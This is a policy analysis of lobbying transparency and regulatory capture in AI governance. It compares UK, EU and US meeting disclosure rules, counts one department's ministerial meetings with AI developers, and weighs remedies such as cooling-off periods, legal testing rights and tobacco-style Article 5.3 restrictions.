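In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission recommended a much wider disclosure system. Keir Starmer had requested the commission's review in March, in response to allegations about the relationship between Peter Mandelson, his former ambassador to Washington, and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026) reports that companies' own lobbyists would have to register and that the returns would include special advisers' meetings. *The lobbying review* (Spotlight on Corruption, 2026) adds that the returns would also cover WhatsApp messages and informal meetings, for example at party conferences.

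None of this was in force by late November. Phil Brickell, a Labour MP, complained on 24 November that the government had not responded after more than four months (Geoghegan, 2026, *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?*). The full system would probably need a new law, though ministers could start publishing special advisers' meetings without one.

In 2026, Parliament removed the names of MPs' staff from the public register of staff members' outside interests. Macpherson (2026) notes in *Transparency changes* that reporters had used the names to find that Jonathan Reynolds, then Labour's business spokesman, had somebody on loan from HSBC in his office. The MP who chairs the Standards Committee defended the change as a proportionate response to threats against staff. That is a serious reason, but the change also removed one of the few public sources of information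 on staff whom companies lend to politicians.

### The European Union's wider net

The EU's Transparency Register covers companies' own staff, as well as consultancies, trade associations and campaign groups. Registration is formally voluntary, but in practice an organisation has to register if it wants to meet a commissioner, so Google and OpenAI cannot avoid it as they avoid the British one. The EU register also has no equivalent of the 20% test. Each organisation lists the EU laws it is trying to influence and gives a range for its yearly lobbying costs, and its entry links to its published meetings with the Commission.

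Until the end of 2024, the Commission published only the meetings held by commissioners, their personal advisers and directors-general, about 400 people. In December 2024 it extended the duty to everyone in a management post, about 1,500 people, and required them to publish minutes as well, starting in January 2025. Heads of unit at the EU AI Office therefore now have to list meetings with the model providers they supervise, while their British and American counterparts do not.

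The rules still don't cover staff below management level. A technical officer at the AI Office who spends an afternoon with a developer's engineers does not have to publish anything, and neither does a commissioner who meets a chief executive by chance at a conference. Alemanno (2026), in *The EU's Blind Spot on Staff Ethics*, argues more generally that reforms after a series of scandals concentrated on elected and appointed politicians, while career staff largely escaped the same scrutiny. The 2024 rules partly address this criticism, but they cover only managers' meetings.

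Text messages are the best-known gap. In 2021 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, exchanged texts with the head of Pfizer while the Commission was negotiating a very large purchase of Covid-19 vaccines. The New York Times asked for the messages, and the Commission said it did not hold them. In May 2025 the EU's General Court ruled in the newspaper's favor because the Commission had not given a credible explanation for not having the messages, but the newspaper still did not get them.

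### One department's meetings, counted

The British returns are detailed enough to analyse entry by entry. DSIT (2026) listed 223 entries for its five ministers between October and December 2025. Six of the companies listed make widely used general-purpose models: Amazon, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sorting every entry gives this result:

| Entry | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One of the six companies on its own | 16 | 7.2% |
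| A group event that included at least one of them | 3 | 1.3% |
| Anybody else, with AI in the stated purpose | 68 | 30.5% |
| Anybody else, with no mention of AI | 136 | 61.0% |

The first figure depends on several judgements. Three of the 16 entries are probably meetings with Google, but this isn't certain, and without them the share is 5.8%. Ten entries for 26 November give the same purpose, discussing industry's reaction to the Budget, so they may record one call with many guests (the software company Sage is listed twice). IBM also trains its own models, and including it would add two entries. Reasonable choices on all these points give a share between 5% and 10%.

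AI developers took up a small part of these ministers' diaries, but about a third of the entries concerned AI in some way. Ministers heard about AI mostly from others, including chip companies, data centre builders, investors, universities, musicians and trade unions. This group is more varied than one would expect from the campaigners' figures on data centres, although those figures cover a different subject and a longer period.

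The small share does not show that developers had little contact with the department. Anthropic is not on the list, but it had an agreement with DSIT and its staff were working with UK AISI. Testers talk to developers far more often than ministers do, and no return covers testers. DSIT (2026) publishes a separate list for its most senior officials, in which some entries give the purpose only as "Regular update meeting".

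### What the "purpose" column leaves out

Seventeen of the 223 entries give the same purpose, "To discuss the UK's AI ecosystem". They include meetings with Cohere, Amazon Web Services, the investment bank Lazard and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which are unlikely to have all wanted the same thing. In the previous quarter, DSIT (2025) gave more detail, describing a meeting between Kyle and Cohere as covering progress since the two sides signed an agreement, and uses of AI in public services. The entry for a meeting with Cohere in October mentions only the AI ecosystem.

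Even the better entries leave out most of what a researcher would need to look for influence:

- **What the company wanted.** OpenAI's only entry, on 14 October, says it met the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to discuss "AI Regulation and AI Infrastructure". No other entry mentions AI regulation. It does not say which rule they discussed, or whether OpenAI wanted it stricter, looser or dropped.
- **Who asked for the meeting.** A minister who summons Meta to complain about online safety and a minister who grants Meta's request for a chat produce the same kind of entry.
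- **Whom a person represents.** Narayan twice discussed frontier AI research with two scientists, Jakob Foerster and Tim Rocktäschel. Both have university posts, but Rocktäschel had also led research at Google DeepMind, and the list gives no employer for either. It also has a meeting on cybersecurity with "Sean Cairncross", without saying that he is the US national cyber director. Ten months later his office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers.
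- **How long it lasted and who else was there.** Ten minutes at a reception and two hours with slides each take up one row.
- **What happened next.** The list does not mention papers that a company left behind, promises a minister made, or later messages.

Some entries are wrong. One gives the purpose of a meeting with the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, as "Not set", and the next lists the Information Commissioner's progress on growth as the topic of a meeting with the venture capital firm Balderton Capital. The text was probably entered in the wrong row. The energy department corrected its return in June 2026 because a minister had not attended one of the listed meetings (DESNZ, 2026). The correction dates that meeting to October 2026, four months after the correction was made.

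Publication is also late. DSIT's list came out on 24 March 2026, 169 days after a listed meeting with Microsoft on 6 October. The government can easily announce a policy in that time, and once the policy is settled, critics of the meeting can do little about it.

### Which rules would record a phone call

Mark Zuckerberg and Donald Trump had a call on 21 May 2026, the day Trump put off signing his order on frontier AI. Meta's account differs from some press accounts on whether the call came before or after his decision.

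Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the president is a covered official, and a call about an executive order can be a lobbying contact. But Meta would have to name Zuckerberg only if he spent at least a fifth of his time lobbying. Meta's report for April to June, due on 20 July, would at most show that the company lobbied the White House about AI that quarter. It would not give the date of the call or the names of the people on it.

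A phone call would not appear in the other American records either. Visitor logs list only visits, so the call would be missing even if the White House published them. Financial disclosures would not mention it, because no gift or payment changed hands. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's own office.

The best chance of learning who spoke to Trump before he made his decision is the Presidential Records Act, which lets the public request a president's records starting five years after he leaves office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so requests could start in January 2034, and he could keep some records closed until 2041. The records can show the call only if the White House logged it, which is less likely if it went through a mobile phone.

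If a company head made the same call to a British prime minister, it would not appear in the lobbying register, because the caller works for the company. If the prime minister's office had arranged the call, it should appear in the return some months later, perhaps described as a discussion of AI. DSIT's list includes a few calls, for example with BT about women in technology. If the company head rang the prime minister's mobile, nobody would have to list the call. A freedom of information request might produce a note of it if someone had written one.

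The Commission's president would have to publicly disclose an arranged call with a company within about two weeks, and refuse the call if the company had not registered. The Commission's rules do not cover unplanned calls. They also do not apply to national leaders such as the French president or the German chancellor, who negotiate EU laws but follow their own countries' lobbying rules.

According to Transparency International UK, a lobbyist in Scotland must declare a video call with a minister, but not if the camera is off.

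### Why an open country can look more captured

Most published counts of AI companies' meetings with politicians come from Britain and Brussels, because officials there publish lists of their meetings. There are few comparable American counts, although American companies have at least as much access to their own government. The British and European counts are therefore not evidence that those governments are the most influenced.

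The number of contacts on record is roughly

contacts on record = actual contacts × share that the rules capture

Suppose officials in one country have 200 private contacts with AI companies in a year, and its disclosure rules cover 80% of them, so it publishes 160. Officials in a second country have 1,000 contacts, but its rules cover only 10%, so it publishes 100. Newspapers will report that the first government is much closer to industry, even though the second has five times as many contacts.

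The same thing happens when a single government becomes more open. The number of Commission officials who must publish their meetings rose from about 400 to about 1,500. If each had ten meetings a year with outside groups, the published total would rise from 4,000 to 15,000 without any increase in lobbying. Someone who compared 2024 with 2025 without knowing about the new rules would mistake this for a lobbying boom. Similarly, a comparison of published records would suggest that special advisers in Northern Ireland meet outside organisations while those at DSIT meet almost nobody.

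This is unfair to open governments and gives politicians a reason to avoid openness. The headline that called Kyle "too cosy" with technology companies was based on figures his own department had published. Journalists could not write an equivalent story about David Sacks from official lists, because there weren't any. There is also no common standard that would make governments' lists comparable. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has agreed principles on lobbying, but its 2014 review found that members followed them unevenly.

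Rankings of countries' rules avoid this problem, but they don't measure which government companies influence more. Spotlight on Corruption's *Lobbying review* (2026) said that the UK was falling behind the EU and other comparable places on lobbying transparency, which is a fair judgement of the rules.

Researchers could estimate how many contacts are missing from the records if two separate lists of the same meetings existed. If officials listed 40 meetings with AI companies, the companies listed 20, and 10 were on both lists, officials would have recorded half of the companies' 20. If they recorded half of all meetings, there were about 80 (40 × 20 ÷ 10). Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that a meeting on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. Meetings that both sides wanted to hide would be on neither, so the true number would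 probably be higher.

None of the three systems allows this. American companies report which agencies they contacted but not individual meetings, British companies report nothing about their own staff, and the EU's register takes its meeting records from the Commission's lists.

For now, the safest comparisons are within one office under one set of rules. For example, the rise in Kyle's meetings with American technology companies in early 2025 is probably real, because he held the same post under the same rules throughout, although part of the increase came from his trip to San Francisco.

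## Proposals to limit informal influence without losing expertise

Better records would show who talked to whom, but might not change the conversations much. Other proposals would limit who can hire officials, determine who else regulators hear from, or give testers a right to access models they can now use only with developers' permission. Nearly all of these proposals require money, time or expertise, and AI regulators are already short of expertise.

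### Publishing contact within weeks

Transparency International UK wants the British and Scottish governments to include in their records the calls, messages and advisers' meetings they now leave out. A stricter rule would also require publication within weeks. Either rule would need to define substantive contact, because government testers may exchange dozens of messages a day with a developer's engineers, and listing them all would make the few important ones hard to find. A sensible test is whether anyone asked for a policy, argued about one or offered the official something.

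Publishing contacts between companies and officials leaves a company free to make its case. It also lets others respond before the official acts, provided that publication comes soon enough. Under a two-week limit like the European Commission's, the White House would have had to list the phone calls of 21 May 2026 by 4 June, two days after Trump signed the revised order. The same limit would have given others time to respond while agencies were designing the framework on reviewing frontier models, which took two months. Scottish lobbying returns are due only every six months, so a government may settle a matter before the lobbying on it is disclosed.

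Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. One thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly, though another considered the US laws on lobbying and foreign agents effective and strictly enforced. Britain's experience with tobacco supports the doubters. Departments disclose their meetings with tobacco representatives but give only limited details, not full minutes, according to the University of Bath's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025).

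Publishing minutes of meetings with companies takes little clerical work, but it could make the companies less candid. A company may hesitate to describe a security flaw if the minutes will be public in a fortnight. Governments could publish the minutes on time but hold back the technical details until the company has fixed the flaw.

Naming the companies that lend staff would cost even less. Outsiders could then ask whether a secondee was drafting rules that would apply to their own employer. The British Treasury has already told Parliament who lent it staff, so the practical obstacles can't be great. To protect privacy in very small teams, a department could publish the company, the policy area and the dates without the person's name.

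### Cooling-off periods and pay

A longer ban on lobbying former colleagues makes a recruit's contacts less valuable, because more of those colleagues will have moved on by the time it ends. But it does little to stop officials from doing favours before they leave, as the patent examiners did.

A ban on taking the job at all would address those favours, but many good candidates would then turn down government testing posts. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a tester barred from all of them for two years would have few other places to use the same skills, and by the end would know mostly about obsolete models. This objection is much weaker for ministers and political advisers, who have other careers open to them. Their contacts are also a larger part of why companies hire them, so there is a good case for stricter limits on them than on testers.

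Governments could also pay departing testers to wait before joining a developer. If a testing body lost 15 testers a year on salaries of £150,000, paying each of them for six months would cost about £1.1 million a year. That is cheap if it keeps details of unreleased models from going straight to a competitor.

Higher salaries would make industry jobs less attractive to government AI testers. Paying 100 testers an extra $200,000 each per year would cost $20 million, twice CAISI's reported budget in spring 2026. That is a fifth of the $100 million a year that GAAIA, a federal proposal, would authorise for CAISI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Patent examiners were most lenient when private employers were hiring heavily, so a smaller pay gap should help. But AI companies can offer shares that no government can match, and nobody has tested how a raise would affect AI testers' judgement.

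One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that government reviews of conflicts of interest are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics offices don't know the companies or the jobs in them. Training those offices on the AI industry would cost little and wouldn't deter experts from working in government.

### A legal right to test models

If British and American testing bodies had a legal right to test models, they would no longer depend on developers' goodwill for access. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders to make independent audits mandatory, arguing that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow.

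The EU already has a power of this kind under the AI Act. The Commission can require access to a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and can fine a company that refuses. The Act scheduled enforcement to start in August 2026, so there is little experience of it yet. The power is better suited to investigating a concern than to testing every model before release.

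By December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They differ most on who would do the testing:

- **SAFE AI Act (draft).** Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them.
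- **MONITOR Act.** Independent organisations would do the verification, and a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **FRONTIER Act.** Independent organisations would also do the verification, but without binding federal safety standards.

A right to test models is useful only if the regulator has the staff to exercise it. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about another proposal, which would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers release them if it missed a deadline. At the recent pace of about two new models a month, CAISI would be testing two models at any time if each test took 30 days, and six if each took 90. If it could staff only one team, some models would be released untested. A company that wanted a weaker law could then lobby against CAISI's budget instead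 of trying to influence its testers.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private verifiers, arguing that adequate tests do not exist yet and someone has to develop them fast. The Institute for Security and Technology, however, argues that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run service could be faster and more independent. Private verifiers would also bring back some of the old dependence on developers if developers chose and paid them. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary would license and oversee the verifiers (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026), so they would also have a reason to please the government.

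A right of access would not have prevented the White House from telling CAISI to pause its public reports, so a law would also need to require publication. Companies would have a much stronger incentive to influence testers who could block a release. A chief executive who now phones the president about the length of a review would have far more reason to phone about its result.

### Rotating testers and adding a second team

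Rotating testers among companies would sacrifice some continuity, since a tester who has just learned how one developer's agents work would have to start again at another. The evidence for rotation from American banking is only indirect.

The SAFE AI Act would make this problem more urgent, because evaluators would work inside AI companies much as bank examiners work inside banks. If capture can set in within three weeks, as one person at the New York Fed recalled, rotating evaluators every year would be too slow, and rotating them every month would leave nobody who understood the company. It would probably be better to have a second team that has never worked at the company repeat some of the tests and read the draft report.

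### Access and money for independent experts

Guaranteed places for independent experts and civil society groups would reduce the risk of information capture, but it matters when these groups are included. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a proposal exists is potentially the most important because it determines what the draft looks like. Including many participants also does not ensure equal access, since model providers had their own workshops even in the EU's very large consultation on its code of practice.

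Outsiders also need resources, because a university researcher with no access to a model and little computing power can object to a developer's claim but can't check it. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend independent funding and more technical capacity outside industry, and one of their interviewees suggested public AI infrastructure. They acknowledge that consulting more people can slow policy down, which is a real drawback when models change every few months.

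Outsiders can be paid to monitor industry influence, as in tobacco control, where civil society groups supported by Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation compile a regular index of how well governments resist the industry. An AI version would have trouble finding donors as independent of the industry, because the Gates fortune came from Microsoft and many other funders of AI policy work made their money in technology. Government grants avoid that problem, but a minister who dislikes the criticism can cut them off.

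### The tobacco treaty's stricter rule

The strictest precedent, from tobacco control, assumes that officials should avoid the industry. The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a World Health Organization (WHO) treaty, obliges member countries under Article 5.3 to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. In November 2008 the members adopted WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which rest on the principle of a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health. The treaty is binding, but the guidelines only encourage governments to act as far as national law allows. The United States is not a party to the treaty.

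Applied to AI companies, the guidelines would forbid much of what is now routine.

| Channel | What the tobacco guidelines recommend | What AI companies can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Only when strictly necessary for regulation, and in public where possible | Meet ministers and advisers privately on any subject |
| Voluntary agreements | Governments refuse them | Agree voluntary testing with the US and British testing bodies |
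| Advisory seats | No industry employees | Hold seats on the US president's science council |
| Gifts | None | Buy a US official a $20 lunch |
| Drafting | Governments refuse industry drafts and offers of help | Comment on unpublished drafts and lend staff to policy teams |
| Job moves | Officials give notice if they plan to join the industry | Hire former officials, subject to cooling-off rules |

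Even the tobacco guidelines recommend no general ban on officials taking industry jobs after they leave. They recommend only that, for a set period after leaving, officials who worked on tobacco policy report any plans to work for the industry, and that applicants for those posts declare any past work for it.

### How well governments follow it

Most governments have done little. Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, checked 155 countries against 24 of the recommendations. Two-thirds had told the WHO that they were taking action under Article 5.3, but on average, countries had adopted only 16% of the recommendations, or about four of the 24.

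That figure is rough. The researchers gave full credit for partial action, which makes governments look more compliant, but they also relied on vague official reports and received only 15 replies after emailing 104 countries. Most of the compliance came from general conflict-of-interest rules that already existed. New measures usually covered only the health ministry, which leaves the industry free to visit the finance ministry instead. Uganda has written Article 5.3 into its own law, yet in April 2025 a parliamentary finance committee invited tobacco companies to advise on tobacco taxes, according to the *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025).

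The index covers 100 countries. Of the 90 it had scored before, 46 got worse since the previous edition and 34 improved. National campaign groups do the scoring from public information, so a government that publishes more may look worse. The scores also mix influence with policy. The Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index* reported that New Zealand fell from 2nd place to 53rd in two years, partly because it repealed a law to create a smoke-free generation. A new government may repeal such a law because its voters dislike it, rather than because the industry influenced it.

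Some of the individual cases are much more convincing, and hardly any AI case has evidence as direct. In Slovenia, 38 members of parliament proposed a three-year delay to plain cigarette packaging, and documents the anti-corruption commission released showed that they had copied lobbyists' text into the bill. Malaysia's deputy health minister admitted in parliament that the industry had successfully lobbied against a ban on sales to anyone born in 2007 or later.

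It is harder to show that keeping the industry out improves health. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* compares 30 countries and finds weaker tobacco control and more daily smoking where interference scores were higher. But a government that takes smoking seriously is likely to both turn down the industry's invitations and pass strong laws, so the pattern would appear even if the invitations had no effect.

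### Whether AI is like tobacco

Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against tobacco and other industries to argue for binding rules on contact between government and AI companies. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, whereas AI has many uses that governments rightly want. AI companies also share their regulators' interest in preventing a disaster caused by a model, though they may accept more risk of one.

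The more important difference between tobacco and AI is how much regulators depend on companies for knowledge. A health ministry needs very little from cigarette manufacturers, because it can buy their products in a shop and has known for decades that taxes and advertising bans reduce smoking. An AI testing body can't buy an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, and it often needs help from the developer's engineers. Britain would need to give UK AISI a legal right of access to models before adopting the tobacco guidelines for AI. The guidelines would require the institute to give up its voluntary agreements, and without a legal right it would lose access to the models it exists to test.

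Tobacco regulators faced a smaller version of this problem with e-cigarettes, whose risks were less well understood, as is always the case with frontier AI. *Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House of Commons* uses a parliamentary inquiry to examine how investment in e-cigarettes could help tobacco companies re-engage policymakers. *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) reports that industry interference and disputes between countries stalled decisions on new products at the tobacco treaty's conference in November 2025.

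Still, the test of strict necessity would permit a lot of interaction between AI companies and regulators. Testing a model requires daily contact with its developer, and writing a workable rule probably requires some meetings. A private dinner is much harder to justify, as is a call to the president about a draft that his staff have already discussed with the company. A government could let testers and engineers talk about the model as often as they liked, but require companies to argue about policy in writing or in discussions recorded in a published note. This would keep most of the expertise, though it would be less convenient.

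Such a rule would have to bind officials. In the United States, a law that stopped executives from approaching the government would conflict with the constitutional right to petition it.

### Where the contact goes instead

Companies that lose one route of influence often look for another. Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the World Health Organization*, held focus groups with 258 officials and civil society representatives in 17 Indian states that had adopted Article 5.3 policies on tobacco industry interference. In two states, participants said the industry had cut back its open approaches to senior health officials and now approached junior ones, sometimes through front groups. Participants in another state said it bypassed the officials and went to politicians.

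This doesn't justify having no rules, but it is a good reason to design them carefully. Junior officials usually decide less, so a company that has to start with them loses some influence. Rules that push companies towards politicians are worse, because politicians can overrule everyone else. Rules on AI contact should therefore cover presidents, ministers and their advisers before civil servants, which is roughly the reverse of how the White House's exemptions work.

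The Indian policies had some effect. Several states made schools and agencies end tobacco sponsorships, including one of a spelling competition in Tamil Nadu. One state named two senior officials as the industry's only points of contact, so any other official the industry approached knew the contact was improper. An AI ministry could cheaply do the same for policy discussions. However, participants stressed that nobody was systematically monitoring the industry, so their accounts were impressions.

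### Accusations of capture as a lobbying tactic

A company that opposes a rule can call it capture by its rivals. Wei and colleagues list the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among those whose accusations seem to serve their own interests. The MONITOR Act could easily attract such a charge. Its sponsor, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed the biggest companies' calls for regulation, and a licence is the kind of barrier that Stigler expected large companies to want. An investor in small developers might sincerely fear capture, or might oppose all rules and allege capture because it sounds more respectable.

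An accuser's motive doesn't determine whether the accusation is true. The accusation still has to meet both conditions for capture, including when it comes from critics of weak rules. It also helps to check whether the accuser held the same view before having money at stake.

Contact rules could also be used against one side of the debate if they applied only to companies, or only to those that wanted less regulation. The European Commission's rules require it to publicly list meetings with groups campaigning for stricter AI laws, just as it must list meetings with Google.
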